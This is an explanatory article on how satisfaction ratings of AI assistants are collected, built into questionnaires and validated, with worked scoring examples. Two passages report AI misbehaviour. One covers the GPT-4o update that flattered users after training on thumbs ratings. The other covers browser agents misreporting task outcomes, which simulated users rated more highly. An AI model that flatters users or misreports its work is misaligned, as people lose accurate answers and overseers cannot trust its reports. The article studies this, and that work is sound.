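# User Satisfaction Ratings as a Measure of AI Assistants

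## What a satisfaction rating is and how it is collected

A satisfaction rating is a user's judgment of how well an AI assistant served them. The assistant may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a coding tool, or an agent that books and buys things for the user. Users may give the rating by clicking a thumbs-up icon or by answering a page of survey questions. Companies look at these ratings when choosing between two versions of a product, researchers use them to compare designs, and developers sometimes use them to train the models. Ratings cost little to collect and come from the person who had the problem, but that person can be very pleased with a wrong answer.

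Research on AI assistants relies heavily on what users report about themselves. In *ChatGPT and U(X)*, Seaborn (2025) reviewed 64 studies of people using ChatGPT and counted 143 measured outcomes, including trust and engagement. Of these, 131 (92%) were self-reported.

### Satisfaction, success, preference and benefit

The usual starting point is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a usability standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines satisfaction as how far a person's physical, mental and emotional responses to using something "meet the user's needs and expectations". ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2023.

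The definition of satisfaction includes the user's expectations, so two people can rate the same answer differently without either making a mistake. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* that a short recommendation may please someone who wants a direct answer and let down someone who hoped for detailed steps. Ratings can therefore also rise because people have come to expect less.

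Survey researchers distinguish the construct, which is what a question is meant to measure (here, satisfaction), from the answer (here, a click). The instrument links the two and consists of the wording, answer scale, timing, interface and scoring rule.

ISO separates satisfaction from effectiveness, the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". A user can be happy with a failed task or unhappy with a completed one, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, found both with agents that operate a web browser. They gave nine models 74 tasks and had another language model play users of different ages and backgrounds, who phrased the requests in their own words. Each attempt got two scores: whether the agent met the original task's requirements, and how satisfied the simulated user was, from 1 to 5. When the agent met every requirement, the simulated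 user gave a 5 only 62.7% of the time, and a 3 or lower in about a quarter of cases. One simulated user in a hurry wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent proposed pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, met three of the four requirements and got 2 out of 5. Li and colleagues write that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real users. Their results show that the two scores can differ, but not how often they do with real users.

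A preference between two answers shows which one a user likes more, but not how satisfied the user is with either. A user who dislikes both can still pick one, and a user who would be happy with either must also pick one unless the form allows a tie. If users prefer version B to version A in 60% of comparisons, B may be excellent, or A may be very poor.

Ratings measure benefit to the user least directly, because much of the benefit comes later or goes unnoticed. A student can be delighted with a finished essay and have learned nothing from it. ISO treats harm from use as a separate outcome, which covers damage to health, safety, finances or the environment. It notes that the harm may fall on people other than the user, but only the user is asked for a rating.

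### Who judges, and from what

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that somebody else interprets as a judgement, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a request or coming back the next day. Satisfaction that the user reports is called stated satisfaction. Satisfaction that an analyst infers from the user's behaviour is called observed satisfaction, although the analyst observes only the behaviour.

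*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) infers satisfaction in this way from logged conversations between programmers and language models. The researchers took thanks in a programmer's next message as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer, and took a message pointing out errors as a sign that the answer had failed. They also had a language model score the answers on a five-point scale, and their manual review matched those scores in over 87% of cases. The programmers themselves gave no rating, so this figure measures only how often the model and the human reviewers agreed.

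A third-party rating comes from someone who has read a conversation but did not take part in it. Outside readers can be patient and consistent, and they can look things up, but they are much worse at judging how someone else felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported for their own posts with the labels that outsiders gave those posts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 for human readers and language models alike, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study used posts rather than conversations with an assistant, but the outside reader's task is much the same.

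Outside readers also disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, leaving aside whether the task succeeded. They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. Readers also disagree on the plainer question of whether a task was completed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 logged conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, and agreed on 62%. Many of their disagreements were about exchanges that contained no task, where the user wrote "Hi" and the model asked how it could help.

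### Seven ways to collect a judgement

The table gives the typical form of each method. Products and studies vary.

| Method | Who answers | When | About what | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs under an answer | Any user who chooses to click | Usually right after the answer | One response | Up or down |
| Star rating | Any user who chooses to answer | After a response or a conversation | A response, a conversation or the product | Usually 1 to 5 |
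| One-question prompt | Users who see the prompt and respond | During a session | The session so far | A few fixed options |
| Side-by-side choice | The user or an outside reader | On seeing both versions | Two responses or two conversations | One or the other, sometimes a tie |
| Questionnaire after a study | Recruited participants | After the task | Each response, the conversation or the system | Several questions, often 1 to 5 |
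| General survey | People who have used the product | Days or months later | The product, from memory | Set by the survey's author |
| Behaviour in logs | Nobody; an analyst infers | All the time | Whatever the analyst ties the behaviour to | Counts and rates |

The most common format is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback, most often with this kind of vote. Clicking a thumb often opens a second step with preset reasons and a comment box. It can be unclear what the vote is about. Frik and colleagues tested designs with 13 eBay customers, who disagreed on whether they were rating the text just produced or the whole feature. A five-star scale fared worse, and one participant complained of "too many shades of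 gray". A sample of 13 customers of one company can reveal this confusion but is too small to show how common it is.

A one-question prompt reaches people who would never look for a feedback button. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, shows its users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* page calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric". The prompt records only the rating, not the conversation. A separate question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, and unless the user agrees, nobody can trace a bad rating to the answer that caused it. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page describes one log event for the survey appearing and another for the user responding, so an organisation that collects these events can work out how many people ignored the question. The *Data usage* page names "Dismiss" as one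 possible selection and lists no others, so an outsider has to guess the rating scale.

A tie option can substantially change the results of a side-by-side comparison. Annotators in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* could answer "About the same", and did so in 22% of ratings. Without that option, each of those ratings would have counted as a preference for one side.

Questionnaires after a study give the researcher the most control. Wang and colleagues had 115 Chinese speakers use an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts and learning, in 1,833 conversations. After each conversation, participants rated every assistant reply from 1 to 5, with a description attached to each number. A 2 meant that the participant was dissatisfied and the reply offered too little to base a decision on. A 4 meant satisfied and helpful but improvable, and a 5 meant very satisfied, with no obviously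 better response. For any score of 3 or below, participants also picked a reason from a list. About 84% of the rated replies got a 4 or a 5. The descriptions make the numbers easier to interpret, but they combine satisfaction with perceived helpfulness (how helpful the user says the assistant was), so a participant who enjoyed a reply but got no use from it has no obvious number to choose.

In a general survey, people summarize their experience over many occasions. Of the 64 studies in Seaborn's review, 19 were surveys. Companies also survey their own staff. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes how administrators on its Enterprise plans can ask colleagues short questions inside the product. The administrators see the answers only in aggregate.

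Logs can be collected without asking users anything. Anthropic's dashboards for Claude Code show an organisation the lines of code its developers accepted, the share of suggestions they accepted and the number of daily active users. Each of these figures might reflect satisfaction, or a manager's instruction that everyone use the tool.

### One travel plan under each method

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a long weekend on the coast. The plan includes restaurants, walking times and a Sunday ferry to an island the user has wanted to see for years. The user likes the plan immediately, saves it and closes the chat. Two days later, the user tries to buy a ferry ticket and finds that no ferry runs on Sundays.

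The plan had already failed as a piece of work when the user gave it a thumbs-up, and that rating stays unless the user goes back to the old chat and changes it. A star rating given at the same moment would be a four or a five, and a prompt during that first session would also collect a good rating. If the prompt appeared two days later, when the user returned to complain, it would collect a bad rating. That rating would be recorded under the later session, even though the assistant may have corrected its mistake well in that session.

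A user choosing between an attractive plan with the wrong ferry times and a plainer one with the right times may well pick the attractive plan if they don't know the timetable, and the wrong answer will be recorded as the winner. In a study like that of Wang and colleagues, the participant fills in the questionnaire straight after the conversation and could honestly give the attractive plan a 5, since no better response was obvious. The same questionnaire sent three days later might get a 2 if the user had discovered the error by then. A general survey the next month would cover the plan along with thirty other requests, and the user might have forgotten it or might remember nothing else.

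The logs contain conflicting evidence. On the first day they show a copied answer and no rephrased request, which an analyst would probably count as success. On the third day they show a returning user, which adds to the product's count of active users. But that user's message is about a ferry that does not exist, which counts against the product if anybody reads it. An outside reader of the first conversation would see a good plan and a contented user, unless they checked the timetable. They would then know about the error on the first day, two days before the user did.

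Li and colleagues measured something close to this delay. Their simulated users rated some tasks twice, first when the agent delivered its result and again after seeing what had actually changed on the website. The simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed attempts to be done at delivery and 27% after the check. In some of these failures, the agent had rightly stopped at a draft because the user had asked for one. Excluding those cases, satisfaction at delivery was higher when the agent had misreported the outcome (3.47) than when it had not (3.13).

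### What people use the ratings for

People use ratings to compare systems, decide on releases and train models, and evidence that ratings suit one use does not show that they suit the others. A comparison needs ratings from similar people doing similar tasks. Raters who are equally generous to both systems do little to distort it, but a system that flatters users will gain an unfair advantage. A release decision also requires a check for errors and harms that satisfied users missed, because a new version can beat the old one and still be unfit to release. Training requires the strongest evidence, because the rating becomes a reward signal, a number that scores the model's response, and the model changes in whatever way raises that number. The developer therefore needs evidence that high ratings will still go with good answers after the model has adapted to them.

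In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used thumbs ratings both to train an update to its GPT-4o model and to evaluate it before launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings were an additional reward signal in training. Before launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with people and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Anthropic says that answers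 to its Claude Code survey cannot be used to train its models.

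## How questionnaires are built and tested

Whether a rating is good enough for any of these uses depends first on the questions. To develop them, researchers typically define what the questionnaire should measure (the construct) and write items, the individual questions or statements on the form. They try the items on a few people, check which items the same person tends to answer similarly, and estimate how consistent the scores are. Then they compare the scores with other measures and test whether the scores distinguish between systems known to differ.

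*The Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Malizia and colleagues, 2021) documents most of these steps for a questionnaire about customer-service chatbots, so the scale is a useful running example.

### Choosing what to ask

Borsci and colleagues wanted to measure satisfaction as ISO defines it. They started from a published list of 38 qualities of a good chatbot, removed those that a user could not perceive, added others from the literature and ended up with 27. They then asked 29 designers and users how important each one was, and kept 17. The researchers were surprised that personality and enjoyment were not among them, so they put both back and asked again in focus groups with 16 people, who also rejected them.

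These choices limit what the score can show. Users have no item for recording that they found the chatbot delightful. That may be fine for a bot that tells train passengers the price of luggage storage, and the researchers suggest adding enjoyment and personality for assistants that people use over a long period. Who made the choices also matters, and 27 of the 29 people surveyed were men. The researchers set aside a quality about meeting diverse needs because they could not recruit people with disabilities.

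A panel of four then wrote three statements for each remaining quality. In the focus groups, people confused trustworthiness with credibility, and most found "ease of use" too vague to judge. After merging and cutting, the researchers had 14 qualities and 42 statements.

Trying a form on real answers exposes other faults. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, wrote a questionnaire for judging answers that an AI system composes from retrieved documents, and tested a draft on 38 answers. They found that "logical coherence" and "internal consistency" meant nearly the same thing, and that no item caught answers that repeated themselves. The revised form had 12 items, but a human rater did not always follow their definitions. The rater gave lower marks for "topical correctness" when the facts were wrong, although that item was supposed to cover whether an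 answer fitted the question.

### Finding which items belong together

To test the 42 statements, Borsci and colleagues had 96 people look things up with company chatbots. Each person used five chatbots from a set of ten and filled in the whole form after each one. The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that a single underlying opinion, called a factor, drives each group.

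The 15 items kept for the Bot Usability Scale (BUS-15) fall under five factors. Two items cover how easy the chatbot was to find, seven cover how well its functions worked, and four cover the conversation and the information. Privacy and waiting time have one item each.

The statistics find the groups, but researchers name them, and a name can promise more than the items deliver. The only item under "perceived privacy and security" asks whether the chatbot informs the user of possible privacy issues. A chatbot with terrible privacy that warned everybody about it would get full marks. Another item states that the chatbot "understands what I want and helps me achieve my goal", which is two claims in one, much as the scale used by Wang and colleagues combined satisfaction with helpfulness. (Questions about whether an assistant understands its user have further problems, which the next section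 takes up.)

A grouping of items found in one set of answers may not appear in the next. In a follow-up study, *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022) collected 1,292 forms from 209 people using 26 chatbots, with versions of the questionnaire in English, Dutch, German and Spanish. The five factors fit the data acceptably. Four items were only weakly linked to their factors, and removing them produced the shorter BUS-11.

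### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is how consistent the scores are across items, occasions or raters. The usual figure for consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha:

**alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)**

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, totals vary more from person to person and alpha rises towards 1. If the answers are unrelated, high and low answers tend to cancel out within each person's total, and alpha is about 0.

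Suppose five users answer three items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| User | I was satisfied | I would use it again | It met my needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 |

The item variances add up to 7.5, so alpha = 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/16), or about 0.80. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.7. If each user had repeated their answer to the first item on the other two, the totals would have had a variance of 22.5 and alpha would have been 1.

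That perfect score would have been a bad sign, because two of the three questions would have added nothing. The 42-item draft of the chatbot scale included three statements with nearly the same meaning: that the response time was reasonable, that the wait was short and that the chatbot was quick. As expected, their alpha was high, above 0.9, and the researchers kept only one of them.

Longer forms tend to have higher alphas. The twelve items about conversation and information had an alpha of 0.95, which fell to 0.86 after the researchers cut them to four. Alpha also depends on who answers. The seven items about chatbot functions had an alpha of 0.74 in the first study and 0.87 in the second.

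### Why a high alpha does not show validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. People can answer consistently even when their answers measure something else. One BUS item is "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate". The traveller with the Sunday ferry would have agreed with it on the first day, and would also have agreed that the assistant was clear, relevant and helpful, even though there was no ferry. Ratings from a thousand such travellers, mixed with some less satisfied ones, would produce an excellent alpha without showing that the assistant was accurate.

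Uher (2023), in *What's wrong with rating scales*, questions whether rating scales have any scientific foundation. Most researchers who build questionnaires are more practical and look for evidence from outside the questionnaire.

The easiest evidence to get is agreement with another questionnaire. Borsci and colleagues used UMUX-Lite, whose two statements are that the system's capabilities meet the user's requirements and that it is easy to use. For the ten chatbots in the first study, correlations between BUS-15 and UMUX-Lite ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. In the second study, BUS-11 and UMUX-Lite correlated at 0.68 on a different measure, Kendall's tau. Borsci, Prati and colleagues later found almost the same correlation, 0.67, with an Italian version.

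This is decent evidence that the forms measure something similar, but in each case the same person gave both ratings of the same chatbot. A stricter test would compare the scores with whether people found the right information. Participants in the first study rated each chatbot whether or not they had completed the task, so the researchers could have made this comparison, but they reported only the correlations with UMUX-Lite.

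### Can the scores tell systems apart?

A developer choosing between two assistants needs a questionnaire that separates good systems from bad ones. But most reliability figures come from a table with one row per person, so they measure how well the questionnaire separates people who are easy to please from people who are not.

*The Designometricon* (Schmettow, 2026) describes researchers who built rating scales for the ergonomics of school chairs, collected data from a substantial sample, and followed the usual statistical steps. All the participants had sat on the same chair, so the data could not show whether the scales would rank one chair above another.

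*The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* proposes a simple remedy: collect ratings of many designs, average them across people, and run the usual statistics on a table with one row per design. Borsci and colleagues tried this in their second study, which turned 1,292 forms into 26 rows, one for each chatbot. The five-factor model fitted much worse. One measure of misfit rose from 0.071 to 0.27, when the researchers wanted it below 0.07, and the model gave one item a negative variance, which is impossible. They attributed this to the small number of chatbots, and 26 is very few for this kind of analysis. So far, there is good evidence that BUS-11 gives consistent scores across people, but only weak evidence that its five factors describe differences between chatbots.

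Overall BUS-11 scores differed between chatbots, with averages from about 0.60 to 0.88 on a scale up to 1. But nobody had independently established which chatbots were better. Researchers could create a known difference in quality by making a chatbot worse on purpose, for example by having it give wrong prices, and then check whether its score falls. The score may not fall if users can't tell that the prices are wrong.

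### Scoring the System Usability Scale by hand

The most familiar questionnaire in this field is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke wrote in 1986 at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. Baumgartner (2023) describes it as one of the most established and most often cited usability questionnaires. Its ten statements alternate between positive and negative, starting with a positive one, and users answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The points for a positive statement are the answer minus 1, and the points for a negative statement are 5 minus the answer. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

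Here is one invented answer sheet for an AI assistant, with the statements shortened:

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It was unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It was easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions were well integrated | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It was too inconsistent | 4 | 1 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
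| 8. It was cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 2 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 29 |

The score is 29 × 2.5 = 72.5. Researchers compare it with scores for other products because it is not a percentage. It earns a C+ on one widely used grading curve and is close to "good" on a scale of adjectives. A researcher who forgot to reverse the negative statements would get 52.5, which is a D on the same curve.

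The SUS has no statement about whether the system's answers were correct. That made sense for office software, where the main difficulty was often finding the right menu. Typing a question to an assistant is easy, and the difficulty is in getting a correct answer.

*Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement* (Swacha, Radliński and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the SUS to survey students in Poland, Portugal and Germany about ChatGPT. The 231 students whose answers the researchers kept gave ChatGPT an average score of 75.67, with an alpha of 0.87. The paper also lists seven earlier results for ChatGPT, which ranged from 64.5 to 87.5, with the highest coming from a study of only ten users.

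Small samples explain some of that spread. Swacha and colleagues drew random groups from their data and found that the average score of a group of five differed from the overall average by 5.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for groups of ten and 1.3 for groups of a hundred. Students who used ChatGPT more often also tended to give it higher scores, with a correlation of 0.41. A company that surveys mainly its heaviest users can therefore expect higher scores than its users as a whole would give.

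Swacha and colleagues asked students to complete the survey twice, up to a week apart, which is a good way to check consistency over time. But they used the repeat mainly to exclude students whose answers differed by more than a point per item on average, so the remaining answers are bound to look more consistent than those of the whole group.

### How the main questionnaires compare

Unlike the SUS and the BUS, the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) has users place the product between pairs of opposite words, such as "annoying" and "enjoyable". The standard form has six scales: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy the product is to understand), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. A modular version, the UEQ+, lets researchers choose from more than 20 scales, including trust and usefulness.

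In *Linking User Experience and Business Outcomes*, Werning, Escalona and Hinderks gave five of the UEQ+ scales to 146 users of AI chatbots. On a range from −3 to +3, usefulness averaged 2.11 and trust 0.99, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | Alpha | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS (all-positive version) | 10 | Overall usability | 0.87 | 231 students rating ChatGPT |
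| UMUX-Lite (English) | 2 | Meeting requirements, ease of use | 0.89 | English-language part of the BUS-11 study |
| UEQ+ | 4 per scale | Scales that the researcher chooses | 0.86 to 0.94 for five scales | 146 users of AI chatbots |
| BUS-15 | 15 | Access, functions, conversation and information, privacy, waiting time | 0.87 | 96 people, 10 chatbots |
| BUS-11 | 11 | The same five factors | 0.89 | 209 people, 26 chatbots |

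The alphas are too similar to decide between the questionnaires, and they come from different people rating different things, so the choice depends more on the purpose. Researchers can use the SUS to compare an assistant with decades of other software, and the UEQ+ to find which aspects of it users rate poorly. The BUS suits customer-service bots, and its developers recommend adding other established scales when researchers use it elsewhere.

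Researchers often alter a questionnaire before using it. Yun and Jang (2025), in *UX Remix*, cite a review of 153 papers on human-computer interaction, 55% of which had changed the items. Published reliability figures may not apply to the altered version.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and effort

Another approach is to ask people for ratings once and then learn to predict them. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed this for telephone-style systems that give out information such as train times. They assumed that users are more satisfied when the task succeeds and less satisfied when the conversation costs them effort. Their equation is:

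**Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)**

In this equation, κ (kappa) measures task success, which is how often the details exchanged, such as the departure city, match those the task required, after allowing for chance. Each c is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights are α (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) and the w's. To find them, researchers collect satisfaction ratings and run a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the ratings.

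Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A checked details with explicit questions, while system B slipped its confirmations into the next question. A got more details right, with an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66. But A's conversations contained 27 repair utterances on average, against 10 for B, and its users were less satisfied (2 against 3.5, where the highest rating was 6). The regression gave:

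Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

System B scored higher, 0.44 to −0.44, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A developer who followed the formula in this example would therefore choose the system that got more travel details wrong. This happens because the weights come from satisfaction, and these imaginary users disliked repairs more than errors.

With the weights, researchers can score new conversations without asking users to rate them. Walker and colleagues warned that the weights might not carry over to other systems or tasks. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE could predict ratings in later experiments but could not distinguish between groups of users.

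### How the form moves the answers

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. The SUS counters this agreement bias by alternating positive and negative statements, so someone who ticks "strongly agree" ten times scores 50, the middle of the scale. But people misread negative statements, and researchers forget to reverse them when scoring, so Jeff Sauro and James Lewis wrote an all-positive version, which Swacha and colleagues used. Someone who strongly agrees with every statement in that version scores 100. The two versions still seem to produce similar results. Swacha and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 products which found that researchers could compare scores from the two directly. BUS-15 has only positive statements, so it lacks the original SUS's protection against agreement bias.

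The number of points on a scale seems to have little effect on results. Swacha and colleagues cited work by Lewis that found this when they cut one of their questionnaires from seven points to five. Labels need more care. Mangold and Hoffmann labelled points 1, 3 and 5 in their first draft, but the labels for a single item did not all describe the same aspects, and the raters could not tell which number to give. Scales can also run in opposite directions. In BUS-15, 5 means "strongly agree", but in the published table of BUS-11 items it means "strongly disagree", so a researcher who combined results from both without checking could rank the best chatbot as the worst.

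Translating a questionnaire can also affect its scores. In the BUS-11 study, people who answered UMUX-Lite in Dutch or German gave lower scores than those who answered in English. Since participants mostly answered in their native language, the gap could have come from differences between the groups or from the wording. BUS-15 scores did not differ significantly between languages, which suggests the UMUX-Lite translations were the cause, and Borsci and colleagues stopped using those two versions.

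Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Swacha and colleagues always put the SUS last, after twelve other statements about usefulness and ease, and acknowledged that this could have primed or tired the students. Borsci and colleagues shuffled their items in the second study, which spreads the influence across items but does not remove it. Neither study measured the size of the effect.

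The timing of a questionnaire can matter more than any of this, as the ferry example showed. Researchers who want both users' first impressions and their later opinions need to survey them twice.

The layout of a rating page can change the ratings. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, reports a preregistered study (one whose plan is filed in advance) at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. Participants rated texts by four language models on criteria such as correctness and readability. On the original pages, they had to hover over a small icon to see what a criterion meant, but many clicked it instead, which sent them to the top of the page. They also had to keep scrolling between the text and the questions.

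The researchers then redesigned the form and gave it to five new people. They added an introduction, put the definitions in fold-out panels, kept the text in view and labelled every point on the scale. Compared with the five people who had used the original version:

- Raters chose the middle option 33 times instead of 59.
- Agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975, where 1 is perfect.
- Written comments grew from an average of 52 words per person to 177.
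- The rating task took 16 minutes longer on average.

Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the striking drop in middle ratings came from people thinking more carefully. The extra time they took fits that explanation, although they spent much of it writing comments. But each group had only five people, and the researchers changed the scale labels along with everything else, so nobody can tell which change caused the drop. The rise in agreement is tiny, and the paper prints the same confidence interval for both agreement figures, −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither of them. The participants were also judging the quality of texts rather than their own satisfaction. The study is better evidence that people miss badly placed instructions than that the new form made ratings more accurate.

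### One question or several

A single satisfaction question takes a few seconds to answer, fits inside a product and is less likely than a long form to drive people away. In the first BUS study, participants answered 42 items plus UMUX-Lite after each of five chatbots, with ten-minute breaks in between, and about a fifth of the 480 forms were unusable. Those participants were volunteers in a supervised study, and someone who has just asked an assistant for a recipe will put up with far less. If only the most patient users finish a form, its results will be biased.

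Werning and colleagues used the standard single question, which asks users to rate their satisfaction with the chatbot from 1 to 5. Companies often report the share of people who answer 4 or 5. This is easy to understand but loses information, because a product that everyone rates 4 gets the same 100% as one that everyone rates 5. The Net Promoter Score can exaggerate small differences. People rate how likely they are to recommend a product from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. If everyone's answer rises from 8 to 9, the score rises from 0 to 100.

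Cronbach's alpha cannot be calculated for a single item, because the formula would divide by zero. A stray click also determines the whole score, whereas on a ten-item form the other nine answers dilute it. Such slips matter a great deal when judging one conversation but much less in an average over 50,000 users, where random errors mostly cancel out. Adding more people or items does not cancel errors that everyone makes in the same direction.

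The bigger drawback is that a single rating gives developers little idea of what to fix. Werning and colleagues addressed this by asking the single question alongside the longer UEQ+ scales. Of the five scales, only usefulness significantly predicted satisfaction after they controlled for the others. The model, which also included age and gender, explained about 39% of the differences in satisfaction between users. They also found that people who used chatbots more often were slightly less satisfied (correlation −0.24), whereas frequent users among the students studied by Swacha and colleagues gave higher usability scores. The two studies differed in both their participants and their questions, and a frequent user may find a chatbot very easy to use but still be tired of its mistakes.

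## Asking whether an assistant is aware or understands

Researchers also ask users whether an assistant understood them or was aware of them. The answers are harder to interpret than those about satisfaction or helpfulness, because the same words can refer to at least three constructs, each of which needs a different check. If the traveller with the Sunday ferry says that the assistant "really understood me", they may mean that it grasped the request, that it noticed how badly they needed a holiday, or that it has a mind.

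### Awareness of what the user is doing and wants

In research on people who search for information together, awareness means knowing what the other person is doing. Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022), in *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*, had 27 pairs of students plan trips and dinners over Slack, a messaging app. The students sat in separate rooms and could get information only from a "searchbot" called Max. They knew that Max was really a librarian. In one version Max only sent search results, in another Max could also ask clarifying questions, and in a third Max could do all of this and offer unprompted suggestions.

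After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 7. One was about "my partner being aware of my activities", and another was about the student's own awareness of the partner. The partner was the other student, so these ratings don't measure how aware Max seemed. Both were lowest when Max could make suggestions, and the first was 0.72 points lower than in the search-only version. A separate item covered whether Max understood the students' needs, and those ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

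Because both partners were people, a researcher could compare one student's guess about the other's awareness with the other's own report. With an AI assistant, the researcher has to compare the user's impression with the assistant's output.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked about understanding more directly in *Is That Clear?* They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone later rated the statement "The assistant understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" from 1 to 7. They knew of no established scale, so they wrote the item themselves.

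Two more items covered whether users had been able to communicate what mattered and whether the assistant could produce plans that reflected it. It makes sense to separate these questions because an assistant can fail to meet a user's needs when the request is vague, when it misreads a clear request, or when it can't come up with a suitable plan. Ratings differed significantly between the two groups only on the item about understanding.

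### Awareness of how the user feels

*Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that uses a camera and face-reading software to estimate the user's emotion, then passes the estimate to a language model along with the typed message. The researchers measured users' impressions with the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which has one part for emotional responsiveness and another for "understanding and trust". The second part combines understanding with trust, though the two can change separately. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the clarifying questions raised perceived understanding but made no significant difference to trust.

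Only five people tried the chatbot, all of them colleagues from the researchers' lab, and there was no version without the camera for comparison, so their ratings can't show whether reading faces helped. A high rating also wouldn't show that the software had read the faces correctly. The chatbot's instructions include the sample line "I also sense a veil of melancholy", which could impress a user even if they were only tired and the reading was wrong.

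A proper test would compare the software's label with what users said they had felt. Stacchio and colleagues cite accuracy of about 88–89% for the software on controlled laboratory datasets, but noticed that people often kept a neutral face while reading or typing.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a humanoid robot interviewed 18 people about times they had been in pain. The robot either responded to their emotions or gave neutral acknowledgements. People rated the responsive robot higher for empathy, trust and perceived understanding. This is some evidence that a warmer manner makes people feel understood, although the ratings do not measure whether the robot identified anyone's emotions correctly.

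### Awareness in the sense of consciousness

Many later questions about machine minds draw on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). For that study, 2,040 people completed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Most surveys covered one of 18 mental capacities, and respondents marked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it.

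Gray and colleagues defined consciousness for respondents as "having experiences and being aware of things". These may be two different abilities. A respondent who thought that a robot with cameras is aware of things but experiences nothing would have no clear way to answer.

A factor analysis of the average answers for each character produced two factors. Experience covered capacities such as hunger, fear and pain, while agency covered self-control, memory and planning. Consciousness was linked almost equally to both (0.71 and 0.69, where 1 is the strongest possible link). A user who calls an assistant conscious may therefore be thinking of feelings, cleverness or both.

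Understanding how others feel was linked more strongly to agency (0.83) than to experience (0.54). People may well say a chatbot recognizes their feelings without thinking it has feelings of its own.

The number of factors depends on the study. Stanford University's *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life* describes later research that found three factors: body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as guilt and pride) and mind (such as memory and vision).

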